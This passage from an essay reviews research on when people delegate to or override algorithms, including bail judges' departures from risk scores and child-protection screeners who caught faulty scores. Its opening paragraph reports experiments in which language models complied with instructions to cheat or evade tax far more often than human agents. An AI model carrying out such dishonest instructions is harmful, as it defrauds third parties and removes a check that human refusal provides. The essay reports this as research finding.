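In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and about 60% in a similar game about evading tax. Employees who refuse a dishonest order in effect override their employer, so an employer who replaces them with a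 machine may save on wages but lose that check.

Participants in the die game could gain at most 25 cents by lying. An insurer or a government can save far more by automating decisions, but its officials also have auditors and courts to fear, so it is hard to say whether they would cheat more or less than the participants did. The language models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may respond differently. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the written-instruction experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future.

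### Effort, blame and doubt

Delegation can also save someone the work of explaining a decision. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs, with real payments that depended on both players' choices. In some versions, a player could let ChatGPT decide. Only players who decided for themselves had to write a short justification.

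On average, players delegated 38% of their decisions when their partner would know and 41% when their partner wouldn't. They delegated most often, at 51% with disclosure and 55% without, when deciding whether to send money to a partner who would receive three times the amount and could keep it all. They delegated least often, at 24% and 28%, in the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if both cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly.

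Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people delegated partly to avoid writing the justification. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because no one had to justify a decision to delegate. Effort also can't explain the differences in delegation between games, since delegating spared people the same task in each. The researchers think players kept the Stag Hunt decision because they didn't want to risk ChatGPT failing to cooperate, though it always cooperated.

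The researchers also suggest that people delegate to avoid blame for selfish choices. The evidence for this is weaker. Blaming the machine works only if the other person knows that it decided, but players delegated slightly more when their partner would not know. They may have feared the partner's reaction to the machine itself. Players trusted a human partner with their money 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time. Players also had little blame to avoid, because partners never saw the justifications. An official who must sign a refusal and defend it to a tribunal has a much stronger reason to blame the system.

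Some people may instead delegate because they doubt their own judgment. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026), participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. Their answer affected either only their own pay or the pay of their whole group. They were equally accurate in both situations but less confident when others were affected. The difference in confidence remained among 108 participants who learned after every answer whether they had been right. When people could pass the decision to others, they did so more often if it affected the group, and Bao and colleagues argue that the loss of confidence is enough to explain this.

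Those participants delegated to other people, so the result may not carry over to machines. If it does, a welfare officer could defer to a score because the decision affects somebody else's income, even though her judgment has not worsened. She would then catch fewer errors, and better training in spotting them might not help.

### What people do with the control they keep

People who want to keep control may miss out on the benefit of a good algorithm. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours, so a good trade could leave both sides better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An "Advisor" suggested an offer that the player could change, a "Coach" commented on the player's own offer, and a "Delegate" made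 the move. Players could ignore the help on any turn. Users of coding agents have a similar choice between approving each edit and letting the agent edit by itself.

Of the participants, 44% liked the Advisor best and only 19% liked the Delegate best. Yet the groups' combined gains rose significantly only when the Delegate was available. The model's offers created more joint value than people's offers in every game, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored the model's offers and made the kind of trades people make unaided. This matches Vaccaro and colleagues' results for tasks in which AI alone outperforms people alone.

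Players who preferred the Advisor may still have been acting sensibly, because there was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the player who did it. When some players used the Delegate, those who did not gained 21.6% more because they received better offers. A player who kept control may therefore have cost the other players more money than she cost herself.

Users' interests diverge even more sharply from everyone else's in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025). The 300 participants played sellers of an identical product, competing in pairs over five long games. A third set their own prices, another third could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could adopt the same algorithm as an adviser and override its price in any round.

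The algorithm had learned to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. If both sellers charge 4, they split 60 customers and earn 120 each. A seller who drops to 3 takes every customer and earns 180, but the algorithm then charges 1 for a round, when each seller earns 30 if both charge that price. Undercutting therefore earns a seller 210 over the two rounds, less than the 240 from matching the algorithm's price of 4 in both.

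As Dietvorst and colleagues' work predicted, significantly more participants adopted the algorithm when they could override it. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, depending on the game and the arrangement. It fell in both arrangements as people gained experience, partly because sellers kept overriding or undercutting the high prices. By the last game, prices were lower in both than in the markets without an algorithm. Overriding can't be the only cause of the lower prices, since prices also fell where sellers who adopted the algorithm couldn't override it. Human interference ruined a profitable scheme for sellers but spared customers the higher prices.

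These experiments used a single task and real payments, whereas the survey by Wheeler and colleagues covered far more tasks but asked only about preferences. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each considered nine of the survey's 45 tasks and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving physical or mental health. People wanted more of a task automated if they expected this to save them money or if they trusted the AI agent more. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted less automated. These are associations, so the survey doesn't show that cheaper or more trustworthy agents would make people want more automation.

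Those who would accept some automation also described how they wanted it to work. In two-thirds of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and in nearly half they asked the AI to carry out the task itself; some asked for both. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, an override or the final say. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted to retain involvement, oversight or final authority. The answers support the claim about involvement better than the claim about authority. But participants weren't asked about overrides, and people may not mention a power they take for granted. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people cared about control when the alternative was to have none.

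### Offering an override to win acceptance

An institution may offer an override mainly so that people will use its algorithm. This can be worthwhile even if the overrides make the algorithm less accurate, because the alternative may be people deciding alone. Let *a* be the share of people who use the algorithm when they can't change it, and *b* the share who use it when they can. Let *H* be the average error of people who decide alone, *M* the error of the unchanged algorithm, and *A* its error after people's changes. Offering the override reduces the overall error when

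*b*(*H* − *A*) > *a*(*H* − *M*).

The maths-test experiments allow a rough estimate of how the power to override a model affects overall error. In an online experiment, 47% of people chose a model they couldn't change, and 71% chose one they could adjust by up to ten percentiles. In another experiment, where people picked a method for their second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people using only their own judgment, 18.2 for the unchanged model, 17.9 with adjustments of up to ten percentiles and about 20.3 with unlimited changes. Combining these figures gives an average error across everyone of 21.5 with no override and 19.8 with the limited one. If 71% of people also chose a model they could change without limit, the error would be about 21.5 again, because their changes would cancel the benefit of wider use. These estimates are only illustrative, because they combine two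 experiments and people who chose different methods may have differed in skill.

If everyone had used the model unchanged, the error would have been 18.2, lower than with either kind of override. So the argument from acceptance applies only where people can refuse the algorithm, openly or by quietly ignoring it. If a bank can make its officers follow the score, *a* is 1 and the override is justified only if it makes decisions more accurate, as in the break-even condition.

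Small overrides can persuade people to accept an algorithm, but they are badly suited to correcting serious errors. A limit of two percentiles on adjustments persuaded almost as many people as a limit of ten. That limit would be useless to someone who knew a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked, such as a broken leg. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors, while their small ones brought no benefit. A bank that let officers move each credit score by a few points might make them happier with the system without letting them correct its worst mistakes.

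Control can also make people less alert to failure. In the two-round experiment, when participants learned how large the errors were, satisfaction and confidence fell less among those who had been able to change the forecasts. This helps when the algorithm is good and people would otherwise abandon it after one mistake. But if the algorithm gets worse, the same effect could keep staff content with it for too long.

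An institution that wants people both to accept an algorithm and to correct its errors may need separate measures for each. The bank could cap routine adjustments and let officers make a large exception when they can name a fact that the score lacks. Even if officers are willing to use the score, their exceptions may be wrong, and applicants may not accept the arrangement. The forecasting experiments provide no evidence about applicants' acceptance, because the people who chose the algorithm were never the ones it assessed.

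## Bail judges who depart from risk scores

American courts record what an algorithm recommended, what the judge decided and, for some defendants, what happened next, so researchers can check whether judges were right to depart from the recommendation. Soon after an arrest, a judge can release the defendant until trial or keep him in jail, but many judges set money bail, a sum the defendant must post before he can go home. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges, and the judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

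### What the score predicts

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is, if released, to miss a court date or be arrested again before his case ends. Most of these scores are simple sums, much like the parole score Burgess devised in the 1920s. Kentucky's 2011 version had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A defendant got seven points if he had another case pending, two if he had no verified local address going back a year, and one if he was on probation or parole for a felony. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

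Risk scores are useful but imprecise. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a tool ranks a defendant who would commit misconduct as riskier than one who wouldn't about two times in three. A well-informed judge therefore has plenty of room to do better.

Courts adopted risk scores hoping to jail fewer people without increasing crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites an estimate that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. In practice, the algorithm only advises the judge. Under Kentucky's system, an officer described the case to the judge by telephone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to give the officer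 a reason as short as "flight risk".

### Why a judge's overrides are hard to grade

A judge never learns whether she was wrong to jail a defendant, but everyone can see her mistake if she releases someone who then commits a crime. Simply comparing judges by the misconduct rates of the defendants they release is also misleading, because a strict judge's rate may be low only because she releases the safest people.

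*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for a new arrest, which about 16% of defendants received, produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

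A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but wants to release fewer people will override it often without predicting any worse. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores. But she had jailed some of those 80, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

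Other judges' decisions can fill this gap. The judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to strict or lenient judges more or less at random, and all the judges saw similar people. For example, three judges might release 80%, 90% and 95% of defendants at or below a certain score, with misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5% among those released. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released the whole group should see a rate of about 14%. The court would see the same rate if it followed the algorithm and released exactly this group.

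Angelova and colleagues repeated the estimate at a series of cut-offs, from one that would release just under 70% of defendants to one that would release everyone. They joined the results into a line and measured how far each judge was above or below it at her release rate. Some judges would fall below the line by luck, so they corrected for chance before estimating how many really did better.

The method depends on extending the trend to judges who release everyone, and few judges come close to doing so in every group. The researchers also extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

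### Nine judges in ten did worse

In the main analysis, 90% of judges made release decisions that led to more misconduct by defendants than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate, and 10% made decisions that led to less. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, so the typical judge failed the break-even condition. About 69% of judges (with a standard error of 14 percentage points) did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

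A rough calculation suggests that the judges jailed safer people than they released. About 15.9% of the people they released committed misconduct, but the estimated rate for all defendants, including those jailed, is only 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is very uncertain, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points. But even if the true figure were 16%, the judges would have done no better than choosing at random.

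Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also point out that releasing everyone would give a lower misconduct rate than the judges had. But on these figures the number of incidents would rise by about 1.5 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit them.

The differences between judges weren't just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier record predicted a rate one point worse than the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points worse than the algorithm in the later half.

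### What the better judges did differently

To find out what made some judges better, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, a generous standard. The better group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

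The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. Experience, politics and a law degree didn't predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The main difference between the better and weaker judges seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, then compared it with the judges' actual decisions. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they considered helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have done better to respond to those inputs as they usually did and ignore everything else.

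Little of this information came from meeting the defendant. Judges usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They relied on other details in the same report that contained the score. Weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much about misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

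Better judges were also about ten percentage points less likely to set money bail and 13 points more likely to order supervision, and they imposed more drug and alcohol conditions. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, which makes it less certain that these judges were better at prediction. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found the same ambiguity among parole officers in Georgia. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, 55% of parolees were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% when officers followed it. The officers may have recognised risks that the algorithm did not capture, or closer supervision may reduce rearrests for most people. A court that wants more of its judges to do as well needs to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to train judges or add places in treatment.

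Weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After one of them heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while awaiting trial, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts. Rates fell by ten points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. The better judges showed no detectable change. Jailing more people didn't measurably reduce the misconduct rate among those released.

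Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid memory. Albright suggests that judges may instead fear public scrutiny after such a case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some evidence that scrutiny matters. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to normal, and misconduct changed little. Training might help judges assess risk more accurately, but it would do little if they are detaining people to protect their own jobs.

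### Kentucky's recommendation and its decline

Kentucky's legislature tried to change judges' decisions without taking away their discretion. Until June 2011, judges could hear a defendant's risk level but got no recommendation based on it. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges set no money bail in only 32%. To reduce the jail population, the legislature then required judges to consider the risk level and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Officers still calculated the score the same way.

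Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for the low-risk and moderate-risk group. Part of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level, but she estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased such decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. They also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new about these people from the risk level.

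Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. That fits the results, but so does the possibility that judges simply deferred to the legislature. Court records don't show which motive a judge had.

Release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that increase was gone by early 2016. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that changes in the law also gave judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations, so the judges were not solely responsible.

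Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, and Jennifer Doleac were more pessimistic in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society. They found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with Albright's result, because her data end in June 2013 and cover only the first bail decision, and because some defendants who no longer had to post money would have paid it and been released anyway.

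Kentucky's judges also seem to have used their discretion differently by race. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study in which judges overrode the recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants more often when they were Black than when they were white. The article credits Stevenson, but the study is probably Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a 2019 paper that *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* cites in discussing the same law. "Moderate" covered everything from 6 to 13 points, so the comparison is fair only between defendants with similar scores. If the finding holds, even a perfectly fair score could lead to unequal treatment, because judges would override it more often for Black defendants.

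### A randomised trial with one judge

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a more direct test from Dane County, Wisconsin. One judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Case numbers are unrelated to how dangerous a defendant is, so any consistent difference between the two sets of decisions should come from seeing the score. The researchers found that the score did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate.

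The second result seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, but one judge is weak evidence about judges in general. That judge may resemble the better-performing tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges, or the score may have worked less well in Wisconsin.

Raji and Liu (2025) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score in only half of her cases may ignore it in all of them. She might rely on the score much more if she got it in every case, and the trial would then understate the score's effect. An experiment could test this by giving different judges the score in different shares of their cases. For now, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider review that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

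### What the score leaves out

A judge may depart from a score because she cares about something it doesn't measure. She might tolerate a few more missed court dates to prevent one assault, or release a mother who has nobody else to look after her children. A study that counts only misconduct would mark both choices as mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues tested the first possibility. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the results were similar when they counted only violent arrests. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. When the researchers grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

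The researchers reply that the law in this city forbids releasing the mother for her children's sake. Bail judges there may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so her children count only if they make her more likely to return to court. That is a good answer for this city, but it may not apply where the law gives bail judges more latitude. It certainly doesn't apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims, as the researchers acknowledge. Court records also miss some of the harm that bail should prevent. If a defendant frightens a witness into silence and nobody reports it, his release counts as a success.

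A score also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's legislators recommended no money bail for anyone with fewer than 14 points. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' earlier practice. A judge who set money bail for someone with 10 points may have trusted the score completely and disagreed only with the legislature's cut-off.

Choosing a cut-off means deciding how much jail time is justified to prevent one missed hearing. Albright (2022) studied a programme that released people without financial conditions. It reduced detention by more than 25 person-years annually with no detectable effect on rearrests, but defendants missed about 364 more court dates. The programme was therefore worthwhile if one missed date does less harm than 26 days in detention. A legislature has a better claim to make that choice than each judge separately. Judges bound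 by its choice can still disagree with the score about a particular person.

### Reasons, feedback and limits on discretion

Courts can make overrides harder by requiring reasons. In Kentucky, judges gave their reasons aloud, which was too easy to be much of a check. Written reasons would at least let a court find out later whether a common one, such as the lack of a telephone, predicts anything, and they could also help judges defend their decisions. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected as many as 66% of recommendations to release, and that a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that bail decisions there were arbitrary in practice.

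Requiring approval for overrides may make them less frequent without making them more balanced. In the mid-Atlantic city, the pretrial officers who advised judges could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's consent. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, while judges overrode the algorithm in 18%, but nearly all of the officers' override recommendations were to detain.

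Feedback could help judges learn when to depart from risk scores. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who committed misconduct. This information alone could make judges harsher, just as the violent cases did. A fairer report would also cover defendants who returned to court without trouble, and show the results of other judges who release more defendants with the same scores. The evidence that such feedback would improve decisions is still indirect, and experiments on giving feedback to people working with AI found only tentative support.

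A more radical option is to let only the better judges override the algorithm. On the mid-Atlantic estimates, this would produce less misconduct than letting every judge override it or letting none do so. But the better judges are hard to identify. The average judge in the study decided about 600 cases and released about 500 people. With that many releases and a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone could easily move a judge's rate by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Even with more than three years of records, the court would still restrict some good judges and trust some bad ones. A judge who lost her discretion could also no longer override the algorithm, so she would have no way to earn it back.

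Restricting one type of override may be more practical. A court could require a second judge's agreement before jailing a defendant whom the algorithm recommends releasing, since these decisions became more common after a dramatic case. The mid-Atlantic judges made roughly 3,800 of them. By comparing strict and lenient judges, a court could evaluate that many decisions together much sooner than it could grade any one judge.

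## Child-protection staff who corrected a faulty score

The bail studies show that most judges' overrides did harm overall, but they can't show whether judges notice when a particular score is wrong. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unknowingly took part in a more direct test when a computer fault gave them some wrong risk scores. The county later calculated what the scores should have been.

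### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports about children from teachers and members of the public, among others. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

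Until August 2016, staff in Allegheny County decided which cases to investigate without an algorithm. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that screeners had little guidance on how to use the records, and that the county couldn't check whether they had read them. Screeners also never learned what later happened to the families. The county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) reports that they sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Its director, Erin Dalton, argued in a news report carried by the Pulitzer Center that nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

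The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of items from county records into a score from 1 to 20. Its first version predicted whether someone would report each child again and whether the child would enter foster care. Staff saw the highest score that any child in the report received on either prediction. If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Despite the name, supervisors overrode about a quarter of these flags.

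The county wanted more consistent decisions and fewer missed cases, but children and parents bore the risk of errors. A score that was too low could leave a child in danger, and one that was too high could put a family through a needless investigation.

### Wrong scores on the screen

Soon after the launch, some of the tool's database queries began wrongly returning zeros, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier child-protection cases as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The county discovered the fault only later, so nobody warned the staff.

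*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw during the tool's first 17 months with scores recalculated from the correct data. If staff had relied only on the score they saw, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct score.

| What the screen showed | What the correct data gave | Share that staff sent for investigation |
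|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| A "mandatory" flag | Any result | 66% |
| A "mandatory" flag | No flag | 57% |

Staff were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. When a family should have been flagged, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The outcomes of these investigations suggest that staff chose well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

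A screener who ignored the tool could have produced much the same pattern, because she would have read the records the correct score was based on. But staff did give the tool some weight. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the families who would have received a correct flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

Staff clearly used information other than the score, but the 30-point gap in the table overstates how well they corrected its errors, and it is hard to say by how much. In a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the fault hadn't affected families at random. Among families with the same correct score, staff were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low than those whose displayed score was right. If staff had only undone the fault, the two rates would have been equal. The families with scores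 that were too low must have differed in some other way that staff noticed, and the county did open or reopen cases for them more often.

The evidence on unnecessary flags is much weaker. The later analysis found only 41 reports with an unnecessary flag, so chance could easily explain the difference between 66% and 57%. Staff also seemed more likely to investigate these families than similar families without a flag, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and colleagues cautiously read this as a hint of automation bias.

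Staff were only modestly more likely to override wrong flags than flags in general. They overrode 43% of the wrong flags and about 34% of all flags, a ratio of roughly 1.3. Assuming that every correctly calculated flag justified an investigation, the break-even condition implies that overriding flags would have reduced errors only if more than about 44% of all flags were wrong. But a correctly calculated flag can still be a poor reason to investigate, because it reflects a family's past and the screener may know that the present allegation is trivial. To judge the overrides, researchers need to know what happened to the families.

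### Racial disparities with and without the staff

Critics feared that the tool would repeat past discrimination, because it learned from records of earlier decisions. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the tool had made the decisions alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap was nine points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

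The county then sent them corrected data and advised them to prepare it differently. The new results appear in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
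| The tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The estimate for the tool alone assumes an investigation for every child with a score of 15 or more. That would mean far more investigations than staff ordered, which somewhat biases the comparison against the tool. Fogliato and colleagues therefore kept the total number of investigations the same. Under that condition, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points, compared with nine points for staff using the tool. The gap was still smaller for staff, but by less than in the first estimate.

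Staff told Cheng and colleagues that they assessed each report as a whole and allowed for the tool's limitations. One worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) quotes the worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Staff may not have been trying to reduce racial disparities, but discounting old criminal records would do so if Black parents are more likely to have them.

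AP's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022) reported that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children and that staff disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. County officials disputed what these figures meant, calling the research "hypothetical" because staff could always override the tool. The researchers also published a reply to what they considered inaccuracies in AP's account, and Allegheny County DHS lists that reply beside its own.

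Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" and instead compare decisions before and after the tool's arrival. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations, which had been 11 percentage points, by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about half. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

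These results can all be true. Rittenhouse and colleagues ask whether the county should have introduced the tool, while Cheng and colleagues ask whether it should keep people in charge of it. On the available evidence, the answer to both is probably yes. The studies disagree more about how much the tool itself helped. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the racial gap after the county introduced the tool, and the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues show a fall of less than one point. But their data end in 2017 and 2018, and the tool and the rules for using it changed later.

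The corrected data also reversed a result about accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had found that the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, while staff using it were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result could establish which was more accurate. Both analyses counted a decision as correct if it matched the later outcome the tool was designed to predict, such as a child's removal from home. But an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

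### A trial that measured harm

Hospital records are a better test of whether decisions protect children, because they don't come from the hotline. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a similar tool that scored the risk of foster care from 1 to 20. They were free to ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

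Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were handled by teams with access to the tool. The total share of reports investigated did not change, so the teams must have chosen better which families to visit. They did this without investigating more of the children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills think the score freed the teams to consider what it left out. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the tool paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances. Teams can also be right to depart from an accurate score, because the tool predicted the level of risk and they needed to know how much an investigation would help. For example, a family with a moderate score whose household now includes a violent partner may gain much more from a visit than a family with a long record but no new problem.

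The trial is strong evidence that access to the tool helped staff, but weaker evidence that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have alone. Law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. In their simulations, staff with the tool probably did better than the tool alone on both harm and fairness. The trial's findings on race are also uncertain, since only 4% of the children were Black.

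### Why these staff caught errors

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had information that didn't come from the tool. They knew what the caller had said, and when the tool wrongly counted no earlier cases, they could find those cases in the database. Before the tool existed, many had also learned to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired later would do as well.

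Screeners also gathered the facts, rated the child's risk and safety, and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. An earlier study that the county cites found that their decisions followed these ratings more closely than the score. A screener can still change her mind after seeing the score, but this order gives her a reason to look at the file again if the score surprises her.

Staff's authority to override the score also mattered, and the fault may show how much. Staff corrected errors best when deciding to investigate families with low scores, which needed no special permission. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, and automation bias may have appeared there. The approval rule may not be the cause, because fear of leaving a child in danger would also discourage staff from closing reports. But in interviews that the county summarises, some screeners felt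 pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

The county still uses the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The tool now predicts only removal from home, because a high predicted chance of a repeat report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. By 2024, the county had also extended its defaults. The system defaults to investigating if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, and to not investigating if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. In the high-risk cases, the screener sees a label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do.

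Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the fall in racial disparities came mainly from high-risk reports, where the high-risk default applies, so that default may help make decisions consistent. But a low-risk default makes it harder for staff to make the kind of override that worked best during the fault. AP (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool, amid concern that it could harden bias against people with disabilities.

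### How far the finding generalises

Staff elsewhere may pay less attention to a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and rarely changed a decision to match the tool. The caseworkers argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past and didn't take the context into account. Such caseworkers are fairly safe from the tool's errors but also gain little from it when it is right.

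The kind of fault also matters. The Allegheny fault hid facts that staff could look up elsewhere. Nobody has shown that they would notice if a tool gave too much weight to a correct fact, or if the records contained a false entry. The result is therefore consistent with the bail judges' weaker record, since the judges had to improve on scores that worked as intended and mostly relied on details in the same report. It is also consistent with automation bias among pilots in simulators, who may have less time to check a second source.

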